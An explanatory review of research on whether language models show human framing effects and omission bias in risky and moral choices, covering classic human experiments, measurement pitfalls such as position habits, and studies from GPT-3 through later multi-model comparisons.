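# Do language models acquire human framing biases in moral choices as they grow?

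## Framing effects and omission bias in people, and how they are tested in models

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options in different words. Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by not acting over equal or smaller harm caused by acting. Psychologists have studied both for decades, often with questions about life and death, and since about 2020 computer scientists have put the same questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn by predicting text that people wrote, so they may pick up people's biases. Making the models larger might strengthen or remove those biases, and so might the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

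### The disease problem

The best-known framing experiment is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). In short questionnaires, they asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it.

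One group of 152 people read that under Programme A "200 people will be saved", while Programme B offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. The other group of 155 read the same story, but were told that under Programme C "400 people will die", while Programme D offered a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would.

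| Programme | What happens to the 600 people | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A ("saved") | 200 live and 400 die, for certain | 72% |
| B ("saved") | one-third chance that all live, two-thirds that all die | 28% |
| C ("die") | 200 live and 400 die, for certain | 22% |
| D ("die") | one-third chance that all live, two-thirds that all die | 78% |

Saving 200 people out of 600 leaves 400 dead, so A and C are the same programme described in two ways, as are B and D. The gamble has the same expected number of survivors as the sure option, since a third of 600 is 200, but preferring the certain 200 out of caution is not a mistake. The puzzle is that preferences reversed when only the wording changed. Decision theorists ask for invariance, meaning that people make the same choice when descriptions differ only in wording. The two groups together violated it, though no individual student was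 inconsistent, because each saw only one version.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the flip with prospect theory, their account of how people value risky outcomes. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. For example, let the value of saving *x* people be √*x* and the value of losing *x* people be −√*x*. Under the "saved" wording, the sure option is worth √200, about 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, about 8.2, so the sure option is better. Under the "die" wording, the sure option is worth −√400, which is −20, and the gamble is worth two-thirds of −√600, about −16.3, so the gamble is better. The preference flips because the "saved" wording sets the reference point at 600 deaths and the "die" wording sets it at none. Prospect theory also holds that losses weigh more than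 equal gains, but that would multiply the values of both loss options by the same factor and leave this choice unchanged.

The framing effect depends on stating only half of the outcome. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, describes a 2001 experiment by James Druckman in which participants were told that under the sure option 200 people would be saved and 400 would die. With this wording, the framing effect disappeared. Because the original wording left out half of the outcome, some psychologists doubt that the respondents were making an error.

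### How well the result has held up

The direction of the effect has held up very well, but its size less so. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis pooled over 100 studies with about 30,000 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.31. (Cohen's *d* expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations; by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.) In 2018 he and a colleague repeated the analysis with a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and leave others unpublished, and found an effect of 0.52. Such corrections usually shrink an effect, and Kühberger calls the increase somewhat surprising.

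Replications that report every result avoid this problem. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, reran the disease problem as one of 13 classic effects, with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. They dropped "Asian" from the original description of the disease and replaced the United States with each participant's own country. Kühberger gives their result as *d* = 0.60. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, used nearly the same wording in a survey of 88,181 people from 47 countries and got 0.69. The exact figure deserves some caution because the respondents came through social media and nearly three-quarters were women. They were also answering a question about an epidemic during an epidemic, which Rachev and colleagues had predicted would make the effect larger.

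Percentages are easier to compare with a model's behaviour. *The effects of framing, reflection, probability, and payoff on risk preference* (Kühberger and colleagues, 1999) pooled studies that closely followed the disease problem. By Kühberger's later account, 63% of participants took the sure gain and 41% took the sure loss, a difference of 22 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original 1981 experiment. He also reports a 2022 project by DeKay and colleagues, which found an average difference of about 26 points across variations in what was at stake (people, money, animals, crops), the numbers, the probabilities and the order of the options. How a model compares with people therefore depends on whether the benchmark is the original experiment or the typical result.

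In the pandemic survey, the roughly 6,900 respondents who said they recognised the disease problem showed a smaller framing effect than those who did not. This matters for language models because the problem very likely appears many times in their training text, together with explanations of what it demonstrates.

### Harm by acting and harm by not acting

Omission bias concerns how outcomes come about, whereas framing in the disease problem concerns how a question describes them. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Participants had to state the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate.

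Someone who cares only about the child's chance of survival should accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants answered well below 9. Those who showed this reluctance would tolerate about 5 deaths in 10,000 on average, half the risk of the disease, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine. By that answer, a person with a limit of 5 would turn down a vaccine that killed 7 in 10,000 and leave the child exposed to a risk of 10 in 10,000. The reluctance grew when Ritov and Baron said that the vaccine's deaths would fall within a particular risk group, even though the overall probability was unchanged and no test could show who was in the group. Saying the same about deaths from the disease made no difference.

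*Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) studied how people morally judge someone else's acts and omissions. In one story, a tennis player named John dines with his opponent before a match and knows that the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in one of the salad dressings. In one ending, John recommends that dressing. In the other, the opponent orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Ten of the 33 participants showed omission bias, judging John's behaviour worse when he recommended the dressing. None judged his silence worse, and the other 23 saw no difference.

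Critics dispute the term "omission bias." In the subtitle of *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, Connolly and Reb (2003) ask where the omission is and where the bias is. A parent who accepts only a low risk of death from a vaccine may be weighing something besides the death rate, such as how it would feel to have caused the death. Many moral philosophers also defend a difference between doing harm and allowing it, and on their view, treating the two differently is a matter of principle. This dispute matters less for testing language models, because a model can share the human pattern whether or not the pattern is a mistake.

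### Three set-ups that researchers call framing

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which the outcomes and probabilities stay fixed while the wording presents them as gains or losses. This gain-loss framing directly tests invariance.

Attribute framing involves no gamble, so prospect theory's account of attitudes to risk does not explain it. A shopper sees ground beef labelled 80% lean or 20% fat, or a patient hears a treatment's success rate or its failure rate, and each rates how good the option seems. The usual explanation is that a pleasant word calls up pleasant associations. Piñon and Gambara, in *A meta-analytic review of framing effect*, pooled 51 studies and found an average *d* of 0.26 for attribute framing against 0.44 for risky choices. The two effects can also differ in language models. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss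 Framing in Six Large Language Models*, point out that a study often cited for framing in GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, tested attribute framing, so it does not bear directly on choices like the disease problem.

Sign reversal, which psychologists call reflection, is the set-up most easily mistaken for a framing test. Tversky and Kahneman offered 150 people a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. The same people chose between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% gambled. As in the disease problem, people were cautious over gains and took risks over losses, but here the outcomes differ because the respondent ends up richer in one question and poorer in the other. Answering the two questions differently therefore doesn't violate invariance. Kühberger and colleagues treated framing and reflection as separate factors for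 this sort of reason when they pooled their studies in 1999.

The 1981 article does discuss the two gambles under framing, which may have encouraged the mix-up, but Tversky and Kahneman used them to show a different kind of framing, the habit of treating two decisions separately. The popular pair of answers (the sure gain and the risky loss) gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every event. When 86 other people saw the pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one. Giving a model a single money gamble with its signs flipped can't show this habit, yet much of the evidence about "framing" in language models comes from gambles like that.

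### What differs between one model and another

The size of a model is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Makers of open models usually publish this figure and often put it in the name. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has about 70 billion parameters. Makers of closed models rarely publish it, and without it, anyone comparing bias in larger and smaller closed models has to infer their sizes from names and prices. A model's generation is its place in a maker's series, and a later generation usually differs from its predecessor in training data and tuning as well as in size.

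A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may well follow a question with another question instead of an answer. To test a base model on the disease problem, a researcher has to write the prompt so that an answer is the natural next word, and can then compare the probabilities the model gives to each option.

Instruction tuning is further training on examples of instructions paired with good responses. It teaches the model to treat a question as something to answer. The examples come from people or other models, so they can introduce leanings that the base model did not have.

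Preference tuning trains a model to give answers that raters prefer. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Some developers use automated raters instead of people. If raters prefer a cautious tone, the model may also become more cautious in choices that nobody rated.

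A reasoning model has been trained, often on problems with checkable answers, to work through a problem at length before it answers. This report uses "conversational model" for a tuned chat model that answers directly. Some products can work either way. Chandramouli and Gernand, for example, switched off the thinking step in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash so that all six models in their study would answer directly.

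### The framing gap, and why zero can mislead

The framing gap is the percentage choosing the safe option under gain wording minus the percentage choosing it under loss wording. In 1981 it was 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. A positive gap means that wording moved choices in the same direction as in people, but the majority may still prefer the same option under both wordings. Kühberger gives the example of 30 people per wording, of whom 10 take the sure gain and 3 take the sure loss. The gap is 23 points and statistically significant, yet most people gambled under both wordings.

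A chatbot's answers are partly random, so researchers ask it the same question many times. Chandramouli and Gernand ran each combination of scenario, wording and condition 30 times, opened a new conversation for every run so that no answer could influence the next, and shuffled the order of the options. They also wrote a mirrored version of every scenario so that each topic appeared as both a gain and a loss. In their original set, the disease outbreak always appeared as a gain and the wildfire always as a loss, so a difference between gain and loss questions might have come from the topics instead.

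When the models chose without reading any further information, all six had large gaps, from 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Thirty runs of one model on one text are not equivalent to answers from 30 people, and they give little evidence of how the model would treat a new scenario. Thirty is also a small sample. If a model truly splits evenly under both wordings, a test with 30 runs of each will give a gap between −25 and +25 points about 95% of the time. A gap of 10 or 15 points can therefore easily come from chance alone, and is weak evidence for or against a framing effect.

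A model can appear free of framing bias on this measure without using the content of the question, and more runs do not fix this. A model that picks at random takes the safe option half the time under both the "saved" and "die" wordings, so its gap is zero. A model that always picks the first option also has a gap of zero. It chooses the safe option 100% of the time under both wordings if that option always comes first, and about 50% of the time under both if the researcher shuffles the order.

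On some share of runs, an improved model might take in the problem and answer as the 1981 students did, and on the rest it might guess.

| Share of runs on which the model takes in the problem | Safe choice, "saved" | Safe choice, "die" | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One in five | 54% | 44% | 10 |
| Three in five | 63% | 33% | 30 |
| All | 72% | 22% | 50 |

In these figures, wording had the same effect at every model size on the runs where the model understood the problem. Only comprehension rose with size, yet a plot of the framing gap against size would look like a bias emerging as models grow. A gap that widens across small and mid-sized models therefore fits improving comprehension just as well as it fits larger models absorbing more human bias.

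Looking at the two percentages as well as their difference helps a little. A model at 100% on both is either very cautious or always picks the same position, and shuffling the options will show which. An even split is harder to interpret because the gamble and the sure option in the disease problem have the same expected number of survivors. A model that chose only by expected survivors would be indifferent and might pick at random, just like a model that understood nothing and guessed. Raising the gamble's chance of saving everyone from a third to a half distinguishes the two models. The gamble then saves 300 people on average, so the first model would always choose it, while the second would still choose it half the time. A question with one plainly better option, like the combined gamble that all 86 of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents got right, also distinguishes them.

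Position habits also appear in capable models. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice opinion questions to three tuned models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The models picked the first-listed option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. When a capable model has such a habit, the gap can understate its sensitivity to wording.

A model with a yes-no bias that answers "no" to everything can appear to have a strong omission bias, even though it would show no framing gap. Asked whether a doctor should give a risky vaccine, it says no and appears to prefer inaction. Asked whether the doctor should withhold the vaccine, it says no again and appears to prefer action. A researcher who asks only the first question will record omission bias in a model that may have no view about vaccines. Careful studies therefore put each dilemma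 in paired frames, two versions with the same two outcomes, and swap which outcome follows from doing nothing.

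## Early tests: classic problems put to GPT-3 and its successors

The first studies of human-like bias in language models mostly lacked these safeguards. In 2022 and 2023, researchers put famous psychology questions to whichever models they could use, usually OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and later the chat models ChatGPT and GPT-4. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. One study still deserves close attention because it is the source of the best-known pattern in this field, in which human-like errors emerge as models grow and then disappear. But it tested reasoning puzzles, not moral choices.

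### Twelve textbook problems

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, treated the model as a participant in a psychology experiment. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes, from Ada, the smallest, through Babbage and Curie to Davinci, which has 175 billion parameters. Binz and Schulz gave Davinci twelve vignettes, short hypothetical scenarios that end in a question. They turned off the randomness in its output, so the same question always got the same answer.

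In one vignette, Linda is outspoken, bright and concerned with social justice. The question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but people tend to choose it, and so did GPT-3. GPT-3 got six of the twelve vignettes right, and its six mistakes were all ones people commonly make.

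Binz and Schulz's results make GPT-3 sound more human than it was, because they counted any correct answer as human-like, even on problems that most people get wrong. In Wason's card task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4, but GPT-3 chose the correct answer, A and 7.

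GPT-3 probably hadn't worked out the answer. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K, although the order has no bearing on the problem. The original prompt also mistakenly described the cards as having a number on one side and a coloured patch on the other, even though some showed letters, and GPT-3 still gave the textbook answer.

Other small changes had similar effects. One vignette concerns a taxi in a hit-and-run accident, in a city where 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue. GPT-3 gave roughly the right probability that the taxi was blue, but when asked for the probability that it was black, it answered 20%, even though the city has no black taxis. Binz and Schulz also altered a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball so that the bat cost a dollar more than the bat, which is impossible, and GPT-3 gave the same wrong answer as before. A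 person reading quickly might miss the change to the bat puzzle, but few people would make the taxi mistake.

### A framing test with money

Binz and Schulz tested framing with a pair of money gambles that Kahneman and Tversky used in their early work on prospect theory. In one version, the player receives $1,000 and then chooses between a guaranteed $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the other, the player receives $2,000 and then chooses between a guaranteed loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The disease problem was not among the twelve vignettes.

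In both versions, the safe option leaves the player with $1,500, and the gamble leaves either $1,000 or $2,000 with equal probability. Because the final amounts are the same, this pair tests invariance, unlike a pair made by flipping the signs of a gamble.

In the appendix to their 2022 preprint, Binz and Schulz report that GPT-3 assigned the gamble a probability of 51.5% under the gain wording and 61.7% under the loss wording, a framing gap of about 10 percentage points. People also choose the gamble more often under the loss wording, but their typical gap is 22 points on close copies of the disease problem.

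Binz and Schulz read the probabilities directly from the model, which rules out sampling error, but the 10-point difference could still be due to wording because it rests on one pair of texts. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, point out that GPT-3 always gives identical probabilities for identical prompts, so testing it amounts to testing one participant. To get around this, they asked GPT-3 each question in many formats.

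Binz and Schulz also made an early comparison of model sizes, running all four versions of GPT-3 on more than 13,000 choices between gambles. Only Davinci did better than chance. They then tested Davinci alone for framing effects.

### The disease problem in 2023

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, put the disease problem to ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023. In August they retested both and added GPT-4, which had not been available to them in March. In its first test, each model chose one programme under the "saved" wording and the other under the "die" wording, as people tend to. Google had updated Bard by the August retest, in which it chose the same programme under both wordings.

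This evidence is thin because Talboy and Fuller report only one choice per wording in each session. A model that picked at random would reverse in the human direction a quarter of the time. Three such models would all do so about once in 64 attempts, so the first result is probably not just luck.

Bard's change of behaviour is much harder to interpret. In the 1981 study, 72% of students took the sure option under one wording and 22% under the other. A model that chose at those rates, asked once under each wording, would pick the same programme both times in about 38% of tests. Bard could therefore have passed in August without any change in its tendencies.

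Results on other questions also changed between sessions, sometimes for the worse. In March, ChatGPT-3.5 correctly calculated the probability of breast cancer after a positive mammogram, but in August it got the answer wrong.

Talboy and Fuller also opened each session by telling the model to imagine it was a human without access to reference materials and by saying that guesses were acceptable. These instructions may have encouraged the model to answer as a typical person would.

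### Puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) reported the rise and fall of human-like reasoning biases in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*. They gave 200 newly written questions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and four of the questions to each of 455 people.

Of the 200 questions, 150 were variants of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In one variant, the number of bats in a cave doubles every day, and the cave is full after 60 days. When was it half full? The answer is after 59 days, because the number doubles on the last day, but many people halve 60 and answer 30.

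Another type of problem concerns prices. A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents and the potato $1.20. The tempting answer is that the camera costs 40 cents, but then the potato would cost $1.40 and the two together $1.80.

The third type is about rates of work. If 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours, how long do 4 people need for 4 jackets? The answer is still 7 hours, because each person takes 7 hours to make a jacket, though the pattern suggests 4.

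The other 50 were semantic illusions, which are questions with a hidden false assumption. One asked which famous artist designed the Sagrada Família, the church located in Madrid. The tempting answer is Antoni Gaudí, but the church is in Barcelona. A model could also answer "Gaudí" because it had not learned where the church is, so Hagendorff and colleagues reset the model after each such answer and asked it for the location. If it got the location wrong, they did not count its first answer as falling for the illusion.

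The researchers sorted responses into correct answers, intuitive errors (the tempting wrong answer) and atypical answers (everything else). On the bat puzzle, GPT-1 answered "a lot", GPT-3 Babbage answered about 10 days, and text-davinci-003, a late version of the largest GPT-3 model, answered 30 days.

### The rise and fall

Hagendorff and colleagues reported the following shares for some of the models and for people on the 150 reflection puzzles. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

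| Respondent | Correct | Intuitive error | Atypical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage | 15% | under 5% | over 80% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| text-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The smaller models' correct answers were mostly luck. All but one came on the rate-of-work puzzles, where repeating the most frequent number in the question gives the right answer, and these models tended to repeat that number on every kind of puzzle. Text-davinci-003 made intuitive errors much more often than people did. Results on the trick questions followed a similar pattern. Text-davinci-003 gave the intuitive wrong answer to 72% of them and got 18% right, while ChatGPT-3.5 got 74% right and ChatGPT-4 got 88%.

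The rise in tempting wrong answers seems to reflect better comprehension. These answers replaced incoherent ones as the models improved, and a model has to understand a puzzle fairly well before the puzzle can mislead it. A widening framing gap can also reflect better comprehension.

*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), a June 2023 preprint, gives more figures for the same pattern. It includes models from other developers and pools the puzzles with the trick questions. GPT-1, GPT-2XL and GPT-Neo-2.7B gave atypical answers 80.8% of the time on average. Intuitive errors made up 56% of BLOOM's answers, 63% of those from Meta's LLaMA, and an average of 84.5% of those from the largest GPT-3 models. ChatGPT answered 79.5% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 97% correctly.

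The journal article covers only OpenAI's models, not BLOOM or LLaMA. Its results for ChatGPT are also lower than in the preprint. Pooling its puzzles and trick questions in the same way gives about 63% correct for ChatGPT-3.5 and 94% for ChatGPT-4. Part of the difference may come from the questions, which the researchers rewrote between the two versions. For example, the bats fill their cave in 64 days in the preprint and in 60 days in the journal article. Both versions show the rise and the fall, but they differ on how much ChatGPT improved.

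The results for BLOOM and LLaMA also complicate the idea that greater size causes the rise in intuitive errors. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, about as many as the largest GPT-3 model, but made far fewer of these errors. LLaMA made more of them than BLOOM, though its largest version has only 65 billion parameters. Hagendorff and Fabi describe the link with size as a rough trend, and differences in training data and tuning probably explain much of the remaining variation.

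*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) reports that most of the models' wrong answers on classic reasoning tasks did not match the errors that people make. GPT-3.5 had the highest share of human-like errors, at 21.7% of its responses. That is broadly in line with the 15% for ChatGPT-3.5 on the reflection puzzles, and it suggests that the very high rates in text-davinci-003 were specific to one generation of models and one type of question.

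### Why the errors disappeared

The earlier model text-davinci-003 answered the puzzles with a phrase or a single sentence, whereas 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's replies worked through some steps before giving an answer. A model generates each word based on the text it has already written, so its answer can draw on those steps.

Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether writing out steps explained the improvement. They first told text-davinci-003 to use algebra. Its intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because it often set up the algebra badly. They then told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation. ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell 7 percentage points to 88%. Writing out steps helped, but the ChatGPT models could solve most of the puzzles without it.

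Examples helped text-davinci-003 even more. Hagendorff and colleagues put solved puzzles of the same type in front of a new one. Two examples raised the model's accuracy on rate-of-work puzzles from 2% to 92%, and seven raised it on doubling puzzles from 12% to 92%. On price puzzles, 30 examples raised it from 0% to 78%.

These gains came without changing the model's parameters, so a model can go from nearly always wrong to mostly right without growing. The improvement from GPT-3 to ChatGPT therefore didn't need a larger model, although a larger one may have contributed. OpenAI changed both the tuning and the capability of its models between the two releases and published few details. Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that the improvement came from general training in step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they couldn't separate these from each other or from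 size. Some later studies address the question more directly by comparing one model before and after tuning.

### From puzzles to moral choices

Framing effects may not emerge and then disappear as the puzzle errors did, because training that removes those errors might leave the framing gap unchanged. The answer "30 days" is wrong whatever the model answers elsewhere, so a developer can train the model to give the right one. In the disease problem, neither choice is wrong. The inconsistency appears only when the answers to two differently worded questions are compared, so a rater who sees one conversation at a time has nothing to mark down.

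Stating both halves of the outcome removed the framing effect in people, and it might also do so in a model that states them for itself. A model that works through the disease problem in writing may note that if 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 die. But it could just as well write several paragraphs about the value of certainty without doing the subtraction. Talboy and Fuller noted that the chatbots in their tests gave long explanations for choices that had reversed with the wording.

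Early work on GPT-3 can't settle whether language models acquire human framing biases in moral choices as they grow. The studies with enough questions to show a trend used puzzles, and those that tested framing used very few questions. Bini and colleagues' later comparison of twelve models comes closer to an answer because it covers both questions with a right answer and questions of preference.

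### Trolley problems given to two GPT-3.5 versions

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, did use moral questions, although they tested models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. They gave both models and 30 people 60 scenarios from the work of the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues. They mainly wanted to know whether readers could tell the models' justifications from human ones, but to collect the justifications they first had to record everyone's moral judgements.

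The moral dilemmas in Greene's set are either impersonal or personal. In the impersonal trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the personal footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into the trolley's path. People accept the sacrifice more readily in the impersonal cases.

Both models showed the same pattern as people, and far more strongly by the usual measure, Cohen's *d*. The difference between the two kinds of dilemma was 0.69 in people, 2.23 in text-davinci-002 and 12.11 in text-davinci-003.

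Most of the increase reflects how uniform text-davinci-003's answers were, so the last figure does not mean that the model was some 17 times as sensitive as people. Endorsement can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, so a *d* of 12 requires a standard deviation of about 8 points or less. One model asked 30 times gives mostly similar answers, whereas 30 people disagree about hard moral cases.

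Garcia and colleagues link this uniformity to a "correct answer" bias, a tendency to settle on one response as if every question had a single right answer, and suggest that developers tune newer models towards socially acceptable replies. Shaki and colleagues describe a similar finding from an earlier attempt to repeat 14 psychology experiments, mostly moral and rational dilemmas, on GPT-3. In six of them, the model gave almost exactly the same answer in every condition.

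A tendency like this would distort a framing test. If the model is nearly certain under both wordings, its framing gap will be close to zero or close to 100 points, depending on whether the wording changes its answer. An average over a few scenarios would then depend more on which scenarios the researcher picked than on how strongly the model responds to wording.

Garcia and colleagues call the difference between personal and impersonal cases a "moral framing effect". It differs from gain-loss framing because pushing a person and diverting a trolley are different acts, and many people who have thought carefully about the cases judge them differently. Accepting one and rejecting the other therefore doesn't violate invariance. The comparison doesn't measure omission bias either, since both cases ask whether to act. The experiment does show that two tuned models from 2022 reproduced a well-known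 human pattern in moral judgement. In the personal dilemmas, text-davinci-003 was even less willing than people to sacrifice one person to save more.

### Famous problems in the training text

Like the disease problem, Greene's dilemmas and the Linda problem very probably appear in models' training data. Binz and Schulz give this as a reason to distrust their own vignette results, and the result with the reordered cards is the clearest sign that their concern is justified.

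Familiarity with a classic problem could increase or reduce the framing effect a model shows. A model that had read reports of the disease problem could reproduce people's choices, and so show a framing effect that it wouldn't show in a new scenario. One that had learned why the two versions are equivalent could answer both the same way but still be swayed by the wording of an unfamiliar problem. In the pandemic survey, recognising the problem was associated with a smaller effect, and something similar may have happened when Google updated Bard.

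A model is less likely to have seen newly generated questions, and Binz and Schulz could be fairly confident that GPT-3 had not seen most of their 13,000 gambles. They couldn't be as confident about the pair they used to test framing, which came from one of the most cited lines of research in economics and psychology.

Rewriting an old question only partly guards against a model having learned the answer in training. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new puzzles because the three originals were probably in the training data, but the new puzzles keep the old structure. For example, a lake that fills with lily pads becomes a cave that fills with bats. Text-davinci-003 needed only a few solved examples to pick up the pattern, so a model that had read many discussions of the lily pad puzzle during training could have learned to subtract one day without becoming more careful in general.

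The trick questions are better evidence on this point because they share no formula. Even so, ten or more solved examples raised text-davinci-003's accuracy from 18% to over 64%, presumably by prompting it to look for a false assumption. That habit could transfer to new trick questions, but it would not obviously help with a framing problem, where every statement in the question is true.

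## Gain and loss wording compared across model sizes and generations

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to twelve models of different sizes and generations. They report that the larger and newer models were more human-like on questions about preferences and more rational on questions about beliefs. Other researchers report that bias shrinks with size. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group counts as framing.

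### Twelve models and sixteen questions

Bini and colleagues took three models from each of four families. They compared the large model with the smaller one to estimate the effect of size, and with the older one to estimate the effect of generation.

| Family | Large | Smaller | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (1 trillion, estimate) | GPT-4o (unknown) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (175 billion) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (1 trillion, estimate) | Claude 3 Haiku (20 billion, estimate) | Claude 2 (200 billion, estimate) |
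| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (1 trillion, estimate) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (30 billion, estimate) | Gemini 1.0 Pro (100 billion, estimate) |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B (70 billion) | Llama 3 8B (8 billion) | Llama 2 70B (70 billion) |

The figures in brackets are numbers of parameters. All twelve models came out between 2022 and 2024, so they are well behind current ones.

Each model answered each question 100 times at a moderate randomness setting. Ten of the sixteen questions concern beliefs and have a correct answer. They include the Linda problem, Wason's card task and a question about the chance of tails after a coin has landed heads. The other six concern preferences, such as whether to accept a 50:50 bet to win $110 or lose $100. For these, "rational" means consistent with expected utility theory, in which a person assigns a value to each possible final outcome, weights that value by the outcome's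 probability and picks the option with the highest total.

### The gain-loss question

One preference question, a pair of money gambles that Binz and Schulz gave to GPT-3, tests invariance directly. Under both the gain and the loss wording, the sure option leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000.

Bini and colleagues put both versions in a single prompt and told the model to treat them as separate, so each response contains two choices. They sorted these choices as follows.

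| Gain version | Loss version | Label | Same choice both times? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | Sure | Rational | Yes |
| Sure | Gamble | Human-like | No |
| Gamble | Gamble | Other | Yes |
| Gamble | Sure | Other | No |

The third row gives the same label to a model that gambles both times and a model that reverses in the opposite direction to people. This is a problem for studying framing, because a model that gambles both times has treated the two descriptions alike, which is all that invariance requires. Expected utility theory also permits gambling. Someone who values each extra dollar equally is indifferent between the options, because both are worth $1,500 on average, and could give any of the four answers. The first row is the single rational response only if we also assume caution.

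None of the four large models' responses to this question fell under "other", so the labels made no difference for them. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure gain and gambled on the loss in all 100 responses. Llama 3 70B took the sure option for both the gain and the loss in all 100. The framing gap is therefore 100 points for the first three models and zero for Llama 3 70B, whereas GPT-3's gap was about 10 points when Binz and Schulz gave it the two versions separately.

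As with Binz and Schulz's test, the figures rest on one pair of texts, and a reworded version might have produced different answers.

### Human-like preferences and rational beliefs

The large models were human-like on some preference questions and not on others.

| Preference question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-loss pair | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
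| 50:50 bet to win $110 or lose $100 | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| $5 for certain or a 1-in-1,000 chance of $5,000, as a gain and as a loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Driving five minutes to save $5 on a $15 or a $125 calculator | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Betting on an urn with known or unknown contents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Waiting a day for an extra $10, now or in a month | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

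The percentages are shares of human-like responses. The third row qualifies the overall finding. People tend to prefer a small chance of a large gain to a small certain gain, but a small certain loss to a small chance of a large loss, which is why they buy both lottery tickets and insurance. None of the 400 responses followed that pattern.

Bini and colleagues illustrate the trend with Claude. Most responses were human-like on one of the six preference questions for Claude 2, three for Claude 3 Haiku and four for Claude 3 Opus. For beliefs, their example is Gemini. Version 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten questions correctly, 1.5 Flash answered five and 1.5 Pro answered all ten. All four large models got the Linda problem right every time, although GPT-3 had failed it.

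They then used regressions that allow for each family's general tendencies to estimate the average differences across all four families. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Outcome | Newer against older | Larger against smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Preference questions: human-like | +27 | +22 (not significant) |
| Preference questions: rational | −23 | −33 |
| Belief questions: human-like | −33 | −16 |
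| Belief questions: rational | +41 | +24 |

The evidence that newer models had more human-like preferences is stronger than the evidence that larger ones did. Larger models gave 33 percentage points fewer of the answers that Bini and colleagues count as rational, but only 22 points more human-like answers, and the 22-point increase was not statistically significant. The remaining 11 points or so must have gone to "other" answers, which are neither rational nor human-like and, for the gain-loss pair, include choosing the gamble under both wordings.

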